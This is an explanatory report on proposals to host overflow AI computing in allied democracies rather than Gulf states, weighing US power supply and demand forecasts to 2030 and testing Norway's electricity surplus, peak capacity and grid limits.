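# Allied democracies with surplus power as hosts for overflow AI computing

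## The proposal to host overflow AI computing in allied democracies

Overflow AI computing is computing that companies want to build but cannot power in the United States soon enough. Some analysts argue that it should go to allied democracies with spare electricity, usually Canada, the Nordic countries, Australia and France, rather than to the Gulf monarchies. Those monarchies, mainly the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, offer land, energy and capital to host it. The analysts reason that AI companies need more electricity than American grids can deliver soon, so some of their data centers will end up abroad. A government gains some hold over the data centers on its soil, so in their view an ally with a treaty and an elected government is a safer host than a monarchy that does business with both Washington and Beijing. Even supporters of the idea question whether democracies can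 build quickly enough.

### Data centers, electricity and the wait for a connection

Compute is the processing power that specialized chips supply for training and running AI models. An AI data center is a building or campus that houses thousands of these chips, the network that lets them work on one job together, and the equipment that powers and cools them. In the Goldman Sachs podcast interview *How AI could impact geopolitics* (2024), Jared Cohen, the bank's president of global affairs, said older data centers make poor substitutes because AI work needs far more power in the same space, and converting them is often too expensive or not feasible. They also have little spare room. Cohen put the vacancy rate in America's roughly 3,000 ordinary data centers below 3 percent.

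Training produces a model by running vast amounts of data through a cluster of chips. The result is a set of numbers, called the model's weights, that fits in a file. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests or do work. Training the most capable models, known as frontier training, now takes clusters that draw hundreds of megawatts to gigawatts, so it favors a few very large sites. Inference is easier to split across smaller sites. A country that can't supply a gigawatt at one site might still supply 100 megawatts at each of several, which would make it a plausible host for inference but a poor one for frontier training.

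The split improves security less than one might hope, because inference sites also need the weights. In *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) wanted companies to guard inference clusters as heavily as training clusters, and expected the inference fleet to be much larger.

Confusing power with energy can make a country look much better supplied with electricity than it is. Power, measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW), is the rate at which a site draws electricity at a given moment; 1 GW is 1,000 MW. Energy, measured here in terawatt-hours (TWh), is the total over a period. A data center that draws 1 GW all year uses 8.76 TWh (1 GW × 8,760 hours). Suppose a country has net exports of 10 TWh a year, enough in total to run a data center of about 1.1 GW. If the exports all happen on windy nights and in wet months, and the country imports on cold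 January evenings, it can't run that data center through January without taking power from somebody else.

Data center operators want firm power, meaning electricity they can rely on at every hour, including the hours of highest demand. Surplus power, in the strict sense, is firm power that a country can deliver to a new site without cutting off or displacing other users.

Analysts disagree on how far AI data centers can rely on intermittent power. Cohen says flatly that wind and solar don't work for AI because they are intermittent. But *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, recommends solar microgrids and contracts with wind farms to power a site until its grid connection arrives. It would also let data centers plan to vary their demand under the right circumstances. The disagreement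 matters a good deal for a country like Australia, whose offer depends on renewables that it has yet to build.

Developers of most large sites eventually want a connection to the public grid. They ask the grid operator for a specific number of megawatts at a specific location, and engineers check whether the lines, transformers and power stations can carry the new load at the worst hour of the year. Often they can't, and somebody has to pay for a new substation or line and wait for it to be built. The list of projects waiting to connect is called the interconnection queue. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that connecting takes roughly three years in Scotland and can take five or more elsewhere in the United Kingdom.

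Developers in a hurry generate their own electricity, often with gas turbines on the site. This behind-the-meter power doesn't pass through the public grid, so a project can start running while its application to connect is still in the queue.

Time to power is the time from a project's approval to its first running chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider it the most important factor in choosing a location, well ahead of the price of electricity. Chips and servers make up most of the capital cost and sell for similar prices everywhere, so a country where projects take longer can't easily make up for months of lost revenue with cheap land or power. OpenAI switched on the first 147 MW of its Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, in thirteen months, while Colt took six years to open a 100 MW data center in Mumbai. But Colt's six years start from the land purchase, and the Carnegie definition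 excludes early land permitting and planning, so the gap is probably smaller than it looks.

### Where the machines are now

As of May 2025, almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States and less than 5 percent were in the European Union, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The American share is smaller in broader measures that also count the ordinary data centers that run websites and company software. S&P Global puts the United States at 39 percent of data center power available to IT equipment and China at 22 percent.

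These shares are based on where the computing power is located, rather than who owns it. Google alone owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power. An overflow site in Finland or Alberta would typically house an American company's chips under another country's law.

The proposed hosts have little AI computing power today. All the major publicly reported AI data centers in Europe together appear to contain less than one campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon and the AI company Anthropic share. As of the Carnegie report in June 2026, Australia had no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation. Australia and France both plan gigawatt-scale projects, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect these at best to match what the leading companies built years earlier.

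The low shares could reflect unused room, or they could equally mean that something has been stopping companies from building there. The EU's own program suggests the latter. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 nonbinding expressions of interest in its "AI Gigafactories", a scheme to support large computing clusters, but a year later nobody had started construction.

### How the idea took shape

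Aschenbrenner made one of the bluntest arguments against Gulf hosting in an essay published in June 2024. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level ability or better, within a few years, and thought the clusters then being planned might produce it. He argued that a Middle Eastern dictatorship hosting them could let the model weights be stolen, perhaps to China's benefit, or could seize the buildings and run the models itself. Even if it did neither, everyone else would have to keep its ruler happy because it could.

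About allied democracies as hosts he says remarkably little. The national interest, he writes, demands clusters "built in America (or close democratic allies)", and he never develops the parenthesis. Elsewhere he wants the clusters in the United States, full stop. He even likens an AGI data center abroad to nuclear weapons that a country builds and stores abroad, which is hardly an endorsement of Alberta. (The United States has in fact stored nuclear weapons in allied countries for decades, so the comparison may prove less than he wanted.)

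He also didn't think there had to be any overflow. He called power probably the biggest single constraint on supply, but he blamed climate commitments and slow permitting for it, and he proposed using American natural gas. He estimated that the shale fields around Pennsylvania already produced enough gas to generate just under 150 GW continuously, and that a 100 GW cluster would need about 1,200 new wells and roughly $100 billion worth of power plants. If that is right, the United States doesn't need Canada's electricity or Abu Dhabi's.

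His "coalition of democracies" was a separate idea, under which the clusters would stay in America. He modeled it on the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Roosevelt and Churchill pooled their work on nuclear weapons. Britain would contribute the AI laboratory DeepMind, Japan and South Korea would contribute their place in the chip supply chain, and NATO members and other core allies would contribute their industry.

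Companies were already looking at the Gulf. The AI news site Transformer wrote in late 2024 that Sam Altman of OpenAI had reportedly discussed building data centers in the UAE, and turned to American sites only when officials in Washington voiced concern.

That autumn Cohen published "The Next AI Debate Is About Geopolitics" in *Foreign Policy*, which called for "data center diplomacy". He wanted the United States to seek out able and trusted partner countries, pool public and private money with them, and deal with the security risks together. A summary for Goldman's clients, which ZeroHedge reprinted in *Geopolitics Of AI Infrastructure Becomes Next Debate* (2024), lists Canada first, for its large stock of land with power and network connections, then the Nordic countries, then Japan and South Korea, and then the Arab Gulf states. Cohen therefore included both democracies and Gulf states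 as potential partners, and in CNBC's *Goldman Institute calls for 'data center diplomacy'* he suggested that the Gulf states might be in the strongest position to build capacity fast.

In the podcast interview of 25 November 2024, he sorted the candidates more sharply. He said the United States would need at least another 35 GW or so for AI and could put the overflow in three places. The first was the democratic world, meaning Canada, the Nordics, Australia and France. He did not worry about these countries changing sides, but he said they have the same disputes over power plants and power lines as the United States, and no record of building huge infrastructure quickly. If the United States relied on them alone, possibly none of the capacity would get built. The second was the global south, including Indonesia and Malaysia, where he thought some of the capacity would very likely go to China.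 The third was the Gulf, which had the energy, land and money and could build quickly, but he could not say whose side it would be on in ten years. He did not like any of the three much. His guess was a mixture of the democracies and the Gulf, with a bias toward the Gulf.

Events supported his last point. Phenomenal World (2026) recounts that President Trump withdrew the Biden administration's caps on chip exports on the day he landed in Riyadh in May 2025. The same trip produced large AI agreements with Saudi Arabia and the UAE.

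Two months later the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, published *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025). It proposes keeping frontier training in the United States and its closest allies while supplying less advanced computing to partners around the world. Egan names Australia and the United Kingdom, America's partners in the AUKUS security pact, as the allies that could relieve bottlenecks in the United States. (She used to work for the Australian government.) But she also wants to keep building data centers with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, under safeguards that stop either from overtaking the United States.

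The Carnegie report of June 2026 comes closest to the pure form of the proposal. Phillips-Robins and two colleagues argue that no democracy, including the United States, can build the world's AI infrastructure alone, and that a "compute coalition" should pool sites, power generation, capital and supply chains. Members would fast-track one another's infrastructure investments. The aim is to keep AI infrastructure centered in democracies, and the report states explicitly that it is not a call for a faster buildout overall. The coalition would also be much broader than a plan for hosting overflow, since it would cover critical minerals, safety research and AI incident reporting.

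Aschenbrenner's coalition had not formed by 21 May 2026, according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a scorecard of his forecasts. G7 ministers had issued declarations and the Council of Europe had produced a convention on AI and human rights, but no bloc was coordinating the development of AGI. The Trump administration bargained over its allies' AI policies in trade talks, and in November 2025 it authorized 70,000 advanced Nvidia chips for companies in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The verdict is provisional because some of Aschenbrenner's deadlines run to 2027–28 or to the end of the decade. It is also weak evidence about hosting, because he never forecast that allies would house the clusters. The missing coalition shows something about US interest in joint projects but very little about whether Canada or Norway could power a data center.

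His record on energy is more relevant here, and it is mixed. Companies turned to gas, much as he predicted. But he estimated that a large gas plant takes about two years to build, and by the time of the scorecard the wait for the biggest turbines had reached six years.

### What would decide the matter

If Aschenbrenner was right about American gas, there is little overflow to place and the choice of host hardly matters. If Cohen was right that the country can't power all of its AI at home, there may be a lot. If there is any overflow, a host needs firm electricity at a specific site, which a national export figure doesn't establish, and it has to connect that site sooner than a developer could get power in Texas or Abu Dhabi. Cost seems to matter less than speed, but companies still need funding, and the democracies may not be able to match what the Gulf states can provide. Canada and France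 also have their own courts, elections and views about what should run on their soil, and Washington may not always like what they decide. That could weaken the control that is supposed to be the whole advantage of using an ally.

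## How much AI computing the United States may be unable to host

The overflow, which would have to be hosted elsewhere, is the power that new AI data centers in the United States will need by 2030 minus the firm power the country can add by then. Nobody knows either number to within tens of gigawatts, and forecasts from the past two years range from a surplus of power to a shortfall.

### What the United States can add by 2030

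American developers and utilities plan to add about 300 GW of generating capacity by 2030, but RAND, a nonprofit research institute, estimates that these plans will give the grid only 82 GW of dependable capacity. TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?* (2026) divides the planned capacity into 151 GW that would feed the public grid and 149 GW behind the meter. Both figures are nameplate capacity, the most that a plant can produce under ideal conditions.

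Much of the shrinkage comes from projects that are never finished. In an earlier analysis of the interconnection queues, RAND (2025) found that each additional percentage point in the completion rate adds about 5 GW of available capacity. Retirements also reduce capacity substantially, because the total grows only after new plants replace the coal and gas plants that close. RAND estimated that postponing half of the scheduled closures would add 22 GW, which implies that all of them together would remove about 44 GW.

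Grid planners also adjust for reliability, crediting each plant only with the output they can expect from it when supply is tightest. On a grid that peaks on winter evenings, a 100 MW gas plant might get credit for most of its 100 MW and a solar farm of the same size for almost none. After these and some other adjustments, the 151 GW of grid-connected plans falls to 33 GW and the 149 GW behind the meter falls to 49 GW. Plants behind the meter count because they reduce what their owners draw from the grid at the peak.

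AI companies can't have all 82 GW, since factories, homes and electric cars will use some of it. The capacity is also unevenly distributed. RAND found that most of the planned grid-connected additions are in the territory of ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, while other regions may see little growth or even a decline once old plants close. But RAND assumes that data centers need their full power at every hour. If they can sometimes cut back, the same plants can supply more data centers.

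Government action could also raise the supply figure. RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (June 2026) starts with 66 barriers to new power and narrows them to 17 that the federal government could plausibly help remove by 2030. It estimates that removing those 17 could add 92 to 297 GW. The largest and most dependable part, 65 to 130 GW, would come from faster interconnection, including rules that let a new plant use the spare connection rights of an existing one. Faster permitting would add 16 to 54 GW, and better use of existing power lines would add up to about 7 GW. The remaining 11 to 106 GW would come from backup generators and other on-site plants that could run when the grid is under stress.

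The top of that range may be too high. It is the sum of the four upper estimates, so it requires every reform to reach its best case at once, and RAND warns that faster permits achieve little while the interconnection queue stays backlogged. More than a third of the top figure is supplemental generation, much of which would support the grid in emergencies rather than run a data center all year. Even so, the bottom of the range is larger than the 82 GW that RAND expects from current plans.

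### What AI companies will want

RAND's *How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?* (February 2025), one of the best-known forecasts, extrapolated that AI data centers worldwide could need 68 GW by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030. Because these figures are global, subtracting American supply from them would not give the American shortfall.

Events haven't refuted them, though. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, puts the world's AI data center capacity at about 30 GW in the last quarter of 2025 in its collection *AI energy use*. Reaching 327 GW in five years would take growth of about 60 percent a year, slower than the annual doubling that Epoch reports for the power needed to train frontier models.

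The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects far less demand than RAND does. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA's April 2026 report, projects that all the world's data centers, AI and otherwise, will use 950 TWh in 2030 (an average draw of about 108 GW), up from 485 TWh in 2025. Average draw is lower than capacity, so the gap with RAND's figure is somewhat narrower than it looks. The IEA thinks shortages of chips, equipment and grid connections make very fast growth less likely before 2030, and that growth after 2030 is less certain.

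For the United States alone, these are the main figures:

- America First Policy Institute's *Powering America’s Future with Affordable, Reliable Electricity* cites an Energy Department range of 35 to 108 GW for the demand that data centers of all kinds will add by 2030.
- Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, an Epoch AI overview from July, writes that American AI data centers could draw 100 GW in total by 2030 if the trend continues.
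- S&P Global's *Navigating US data center energy demand* counts about 85 GW of requests for new data center capacity by 2030.
- Anthropic said in July 2025 that the American AI sector would need at least 50 GW by 2028. Anthropic is a buyer of power with an interest in seeing more of it built.

Cohen guessed in 2024 that the United States would need at least another 35 GW for AI. That figure is now at the bottom of the Energy Department's range.

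Requests for power are a poor guide to what companies will build. Utility Dive, a trade publication, reports that Texas power line companies expected total load to reach 208 GW in 2030, based on contracts and on letters in which their own officers vouched for further load. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, cut that to 138 GW. The consultancy Ascend estimated 120 GW after allowing for delays and assuming that 55.4 percent of proposed loads succeed. The 88 GW gap between the highest and lowest of these forecasts for one state is larger than all the power that RAND expects the whole country to add.

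### The overflow changes sign

The table below subtracts RAND's supply estimate from several demand forecasts, so a positive result is a shortage and a negative one is a surplus. The Epoch row also deducts 20 GW for American AI data centers that already have power. That figure is a round-number assumption based on Epoch's finding that a large share of the world's AI capacity is in the United States.

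| Demand forecast | Added demand by 2030 | Added supply by 2030 | Overflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department, low end | 35 GW | 82 GW | −47 GW |
| Epoch trend, less 20 GW already running | 80 GW | 82 GW | −2 GW |
| Energy Department, high end | 108 GW | 82 GW | +26 GW |
| Energy Department, high end, with grid-connected supply only | 108 GW | 33 GW | +75 GW |

Even under the highest of these forecasts, the United States falls only 26 GW short, provided the on-site plants get built. Modest reform would close that gap. RAND calculated in 2025 that raising completion rates by five percentage points would add 26 GW, and the low end of its 2026 reform estimate is more than three times that.

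But these rows assume that AI gets every new gigawatt. *The arithmetic of availability*, from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, compares supply and demand for all users together. The center's researchers expect the country's peak demand to grow by 103 to 197 GW between 2025 and 2030, on top of the 760 GW that the grid already supplies, and about 118 GW of new capacity to be available at the peak. The result would range from a surplus of 15 GW to a shortage of 79 GW. The center's supply figure differs from RAND's because the two use different methods, but both lead to the same conclusion about whether there will be a surplus or a shortage.

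A national total also hides local shortages, because spare power in Texas doesn't help a data center in Virginia. S&P Global finds a seemingly modest deficit of 15 GW but gives reasons to expect a worse one. Serving 85 GW of new demand reliably takes about 100 GW of capacity, and developers want to put a disproportionate share of their sites on some of the most constrained grids, such as PJM, which serves much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest.

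The wait for a grid connection matters as much as the total power available. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, American requests to connect 200 MW or more take over 55 months to process. A company whose chips arrive in 2027 could therefore have good reason to look abroad even if the country has spare power by the end of the decade, because each month of delay loses it revenue. It would presumably try another American state first.

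### The argument that power is not the problem

In March 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, published *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, which started from the premise that electricity is the tightest limit on American computing. That was then the common view. Nine months later Anson Ho and three colleagues at Epoch AI argued in an essay, "Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?", that power is less of a bottleneck than people think.

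Ostrovsky's overview argues on economic grounds that American electricity supply will "probably" keep up with demand. American generation has hardly grown for decades, but neither has demand, and real electricity prices have stayed roughly flat since the early 2000s. The country seems to have lacked a reason to build power plants, rather than the ability. AI companies now provide that reason. Electricity costs them little compared with chips, so a company that can afford the chips can outbid almost anyone for power.

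The quickest way to get power is to burn gas on site. The AI company xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data center online in 122 days, although nitrogen dioxide levels in nearby parts of Memphis then spiked. Developers who can build that fast are held back little by the queue for a grid connection.

It is less clear whether developers can repeat this at scale. The IEA calculates that a 1 GW data center relying on its own gas plants needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of generating capacity to cover breakdowns and swings in load. Turbine orders rose by 70 percent in 2025, and buyers of the largest models already faced waits of years. Satellite images indicate that only about a fifth of the American on-site gas projects have started clearing land or building. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas to power data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States.

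That 27 GW is well short of the 49 GW that RAND expects behind the meter. The two figures don't cover quite the same things, because RAND's may include other fuels and owners. If AI companies got only 27 GW from on-site plants, the supply in the table would fall to 60 GW and the highest forecast would leave an overflow of 48 GW. The on-site supply figure is the weakest part of the estimate. RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* (2026) also raises a broader concern about equipment, and puts more than half of North America at substantial risk of energy shortfalls within five to ten years.

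The other half of the optimists' case requires hardly any new plants. Utilities build the grid to meet demand in its few peak hours, so much of it sits idle for most of the year. The Rock Springs gas plant in Maryland, for example, produces about 2 percent of what it could in a year. A 2025 study by Norris and colleagues, cited by Epoch AI, found that the existing American grid could take on 76 GW of new data centers if they reduced their power use during the tightest 22 hours or so of the year (about 0.25 percent of the time). An estimate attributed to the IEA is that reducing data center demand 1 percent of the time, or about 88 hours a year, would make room for some 110 GW in the United States and the European Union together.

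Either figure is large enough to eliminate most of the overflows above. Part of the 110 GW would be in Europe, which would also help some of the proposed hosts. But someone has to turn off very expensive chips when the grid operator asks, or pay for batteries and generators to cover the gap. Ostrovsky concedes that if this were easy, data centers would already be doing it. eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid* reports that a panel of Energy Department advisers also thought flexibility could ease the strain, but that data centers would still need firm power.

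Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) argues that America has the electricity but has trouble getting it to the data centers. That seems right, and both camps could probably accept it. It also means that the overflow depends heavily on how fast American regulators, utilities and towns give their approval.

### Voters and local bans

In November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centers, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them, and the results included outright bans and temporary moratoriums on new projects (Williams, 2026, *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures*). Voters' concerns included electricity bills, land use and local control (Betz, 2026, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable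 message*), as well as pollution (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*).

Forty local votes don't remove many gigawatts by themselves. The United States has thousands of towns and counties, and a developer that loses in one can try another. The places that held votes were probably also the ones where opposition was already strong.

Texas could matter more, because most of the grid-connected capacity in RAND's estimate is planned there. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, notes that Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship, called during the campaign for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. She made that demand of the outgoing governor, Greg Abbott, and it doesn't commit her to imposing a moratorium herself. James Talarico, who won the Senate seat, wants to end the state's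 sales tax exemption for data centers, which is projected to cost Texas about $3.3 billion. If Texas became hard to build in, the national figure would be a much poorer guide to the power available for AI, because data centers couldn't use much of the new capacity.

RAND's supply estimates mostly leave out local opposition to data centers, because they count power plants, and a town that bans data centers doesn't stop a power plant. The overflow could therefore be larger than subtracting supply from demand implies.

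### Which work could go abroad

Suppose there is an overflow of 20 or 30 GW. Some AI work is much easier to send overseas than the rest.

Training a model in a distant country is fairly simple, because no customer is waiting for the result. A company sends in the data, runs the cluster for weeks or months and copies the finished weights home. Copyright and data laws may still rule out some countries.

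Users are usually waiting for the results of inference, so distance matters more than it does for training. A signal takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer of optical fiber, so 6,000 km, roughly the distance from New York to Oslo, adds 30 milliseconds each way. Such delays can become annoying in a spoken conversation or in software that makes hundreds of short requests one after another, but they make no practical difference to an AI agent that works on a task for an hour. The Energy Department's advisers said that companies could route some inference between regions with little effect on users where response time isn't critical. A good part of inference could therefore run overseas.

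Splitting a single training run between countries is much harder than moving the whole run to one of them. Epoch AI analyzed how a 10 GW run could be spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site holds a copy of the model, processes its share of a batch of data and calculates how the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) should change. The sites exchange and combine these calculations, update their copies and start on the next batch. The run would need about 1.8 million rounds, so each must take less than about 4.8 seconds for the run to finish in 100 days. Epoch allowed a quarter of a second per round for the exchange, which would lengthen the run by at most 5 percent.

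The volume of data is a much bigger obstacle than distance. A signal crosses the 4,800 km network in only 24 milliseconds, but the sites have to exchange updates for a model with 72 trillion parameters in every round, which takes links of 6 petabits (6 million gigabits) per second. Epoch thinks these links are affordable on land, at about $410 million for fiber and switches, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

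Splitting a training run between sites is harder across an ocean, because the required link has 30 times the capacity of MAREA, an existing transatlantic cable. With a single cable of MAREA's capacity between an American site and a Nordic one, each exchange of data would take about 6 seconds instead of a quarter of a second. If the chips sat idle during each exchange, the run would take more than twice as long. Of the countries usually listed as hosts, only Canada could join an American training run by land. The others would have to host a whole run or take on work that needs less communication.

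Much of the work of developing AI can be divided among separate sites. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. Companies also use models to write synthetic training data. Computers can generate the attempts and the data separately and send back the results, so Epoch considers both easier to divide than pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Ostrovsky estimates that the final training run uses less than a quarter of research and development computing at OpenAI and at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, with much of the rest going to experiments and abandoned models.

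Epoch still expects companies to prefer single large campuses, which are simpler to operate and leave more options open if training methods change. It expects them to split a training run across sites only when they can't get enough power at one. That may happen soon, because frontier training could need 10 GW by the end of the decade and no American power plant has a capacity much above 7 GW.

Inference is growing quickly. The IEA reports that the major AI companies tripled their active users in a year, and that newer uses such as video generation and AI agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as simple text. This growth helps hosts that can offer only modest sites, especially for serving nearby customers.

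Splitting AI work across sites would also help the United States, which weakens the case for hosting it abroad. The sites in Epoch's example each have 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. If AI work can run in pieces of that size, companies can look for spare capacity on the American grid before they look to Norway or Alberta. The hardest work to place this way is work that needs several gigawatts at a single campus within a couple of years.

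## When a country's electricity counts as surplus

Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that the United States, its allies and India together generated nearly three times as much electricity in 2024 as the United States did alone. The United States generates about 4,300 TWh a year, so the others add roughly 8,000 TWh.

But that is total output, and nearly all of it is already used, for example in factories, heating and trains. Germany generated 437.6 TWh in 2025, according to the official market data in SMARD's *Record high for solar generation in each quarter* (2026), and still imported more electricity than it exported. Its output therefore adds to the allied total but includes no surplus for a new data center.

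Net exports are a better first guess at what a country can spare. France exported a net 92 TWh in 2025, according to the grid operator RTE (2026), and the Nordic countries about 42 TWh. Together, these exports could power 15 GW of data centers around the clock, but they are less than 2 percent of the 8,000 TWh. Phillips-Robins and colleagues reasonably use their total mainly to compare the allies with China, and they say that most grids don't have gigawatts to spare.

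Even net exports overstate how much power is available. To host a gigawatt campus, a country needs energy left over across the year, firm capacity at the hour of highest demand, and power lines that reach the site. Nobody else can have a claim on that power. Norway is a good test case because it is on most lists of possible hosts, gets most of its electricity from hydropower, and publishes detailed figures.

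### Energy left over in a year

Norway generated a record 161 TWh in 2025 and used 138 TWh, leaving a record surplus of 23 TWh, according to *Status og utvikling i kraftsystemet 2025-2030* (2026), the annual review by the energy regulator, NVE. A data center that draws 1 GW all year uses 8.76 TWh, so the surplus would supply about two and a half of them.

In a dry year, Norway doesn't have enough surplus electricity to run even one 1 GW data center. The annual tables in Statistics Norway's *Electricity* show that hydropower plants generated 142 TWh in 2020 but only 117 TWh in 2010, a dry year. The difference is almost enough to run three such data centers for a year. The table below gives the surplus (exports minus imports) for several years, along with NVE's estimates for a year of normal weather.

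| Year | Surplus | Left after adding a 1 GW data center |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 (dry) | −7.6 TWh | −16 TWh |
| 2019 | 0 TWh | −9 TWh |
| 2020 (wet) | 20.5 TWh | 12 TWh |
| 2025 (record) | 23 TWh | 14 TWh |
| Normal year, at present | 15 TWh | 6 TWh |
| Normal year, 2030 forecast | 4 TWh | −5 TWh |

The last row is a little too pessimistic, because NVE's forecast already includes some growth in data centers. But NVE expects all of Norway's data centers to use only about 8 TWh in 2030, less than a single 1 GW campus would use.

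Part of the 2025 record came from stored water. Norway's hydropower plants generated about 144 TWh that year from about 138 TWh of usable inflow, drawing down their reserves by roughly 6 TWh. Little snow fell the following winter, and by late February 2026 the country's stores of water and snow were 24.6 TWh below normal, according to NVE's weekly report *Kraftsituasjonen veke 8* (2026). That shortfall was larger than the entire 2025 surplus.

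Power companies export electricity when they can get a better price abroad, and that can happen when their country has very little to spare. In the second week of May, Norway sold more electricity abroad than it bought, even though its water stores from Trøndelag southward were lower than NVE had ever measured at that time of year (Moja Norwegia, *Expensive electricity in Norway*). *Low water, expensive electricity* (Vobořil, 2026) reports that by August a drought had reduced water reserves in the southeast to their lowest level in 30 years.

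In a drought, a Norwegian data center would probably keep running on imported electricity at foreign prices, because Norway can import about 9 GW from its neighbors. But the data center would then be relying on those neighbors' surplus. NVE warns that more dependence on imports would leave Norway more exposed to bad weather and accidents, in other countries as well as its own.

### Firm capacity at the peak hour

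NVE puts Norway's margin at 2.6 GW, far less than the roughly 15 GW gap between the capacity of the country's power plants (40.5 GW in 2023) and its peak demand (around 25 GW).

The gap arises because NVE compares the highest demand it expects with the lowest generating capacity likely to be available. Norwegians heat their homes with electricity, so demand peaks in cold weather. The cold can also reduce how much hydropower plants can produce, and it sometimes comes with very little wind. NVE's *Kraftsituasjonen veke 2, 2026* (2026) describes one such week, with record hourly consumption and weak wind power across the region until Friday. Demand reached 25.3 GW on 7 January, and Norwegian plants covered it with about 27 GW.

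Norway currently passes this test, with room for a 1 GW campus or perhaps two. Demand is growing, though, and companies are adding few power plants that can run on a cold, still morning. NVE therefore expects the margin to fall to 1.2 GW by 2030, most of which a single campus would use.

Cutting demand for a few hours would help at peak times, as it would on the American grid, but it would help far less during a drought, which lasts for months.

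### Transmission to the site

Northern Norway had the cheapest electricity in Europe in 2025, at an average of 10 øre per kilowatt-hour, or roughly one US cent. Prices in the southwest were more than seven times as high. Statistics Norway's *Lowest electricity price since 2020* attributes the difference partly to full northern reservoirs and to power lines that could carry only a limited amount south.

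Building the data center in the north, where the price is low, would run into grid limits. In late April 2026 the Norwegian grid operator, Statnett, temporarily stopped reserving capacity for large new industrial loads north of the Svartisen glacier. Statnett said the lines into and within the region couldn't carry both the capacity it had already promised and the growth in ordinary demand. The low price was a sign that the region had more energy over the year than it could use or send elsewhere, not that its grid had room when demand peaks. The north's own margin at the peak is 1.4 GW, and NVE expects it to fall to 0.9 GW by 2030, too little for a single 1 GW campus.

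The southeast, which includes Oslo, has the opposite problem. Its power plants fall 5.9 GW short of its peak demand, so it depends on power from elsewhere.

Local shortages like these can affect people who have nothing to do with AI. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, describes how a cluster of data centers in West London helped use up the local grid's capacity. From 2022, some housing developers there heard that they might have to wait until 2037 for a connection. Population growth and other users switching to electricity also contributed to the shortage.

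### Existing claims on the power

Some of a country's apparent surplus is already committed, because net export figures include power that utilities have sold to neighboring countries under long-term contracts.

Most Norwegian exports go through a shared European market, so other countries have a looser claim on them but still rely on them. In early 2025, when winds were weak across much of Europe, Norway exported electricity about 90 percent of the time. In the last quarter of that year, its largest net buyers were Germany, Britain and Denmark, according to NVE's *Kraftsituasjonen fjerde kvartal 2025*. If a data center in Norway used that electricity, those three countries, all American allies, would have to generate more or buy it elsewhere. A good part of Norway's surplus therefore isn't spare for a coalition of democracies.

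Norway's power-intensive factories, which make aluminum and other metals, chemicals and paper, used about 36 TWh in 2023. The surplus figures already exclude this power. A data center company couldn't quickly outbid the factories for much of it, because they buy it under long-term contracts at fixed prices.

Electrification, the switch from burning fuel to using electricity, also reduces a surplus. NVE expects the conversion of the Melkøya gas plant in the far north to add 3 TWh of demand between 2029 and 2030, a third of northern Norway's present surplus of 9 TWh.

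The largest claims on Norway's surplus come from other data centers. Developers have reserved, or are waiting for, about 10 GW of capacity on the country's main transmission grid. NVE calculates that data centers with that much capacity in total would use around 60 TWh a year, four times the surplus in a normal year. Many of them will probably never open, but a company that now wants to build for overflow computing still has to join the queue behind them.

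### How each source suits a constant load

Each source of electricity has its own difficulty with a load that is roughly the same in January as in June.

Reservoir hydropower is excellent at balancing supply from hour to hour, because operators can hold water back while the wind blows and release it when the wind drops. Balancing supply over seasons and years is harder. Energifakta Norge's *Key Facts About the Norwegian Renewable Energy Sector* notes that inflow is highest in spring and very low in winter, when Norwegians use the most power, so the reservoirs have to store water from one season to the next. A dry year can leave many of them low at once.

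Nuclear power suits a constant load well, and a typical plant produces about 1 GW. In the last quarter of 2025, Swedish and Finnish reactors generated 20.8 TWh, within 1 percent of the year before, while Nordic wind output fell by 11 percent. But reactors can have bad years too. France became a net importer of electricity in 2022, when corrosion problems kept many of its reactors offline. Reactors are also very slow to build, so in practice nuclear power for this decade's overflow has to come from existing ones. Work on Finland's newest reactor, Olkiluoto 3, started in 2005, and regular production began in 2023.

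Wind and solar farms are cheap and fairly quick to build, but they need storage or backup to supply a constant load. If a solar farm averages a quarter of its maximum output over the year, it would take 4 GW of panels to generate as much energy as a 1 GW data center uses. Running the data center through a 14-hour night would also take 14 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of batteries, ignoring losses. A wind-powered data center of the same size would need 168 GWh to get through a windless week. Batteries can plausibly cover the night, but a windless week usually requires gas plants, reservoirs or imports.

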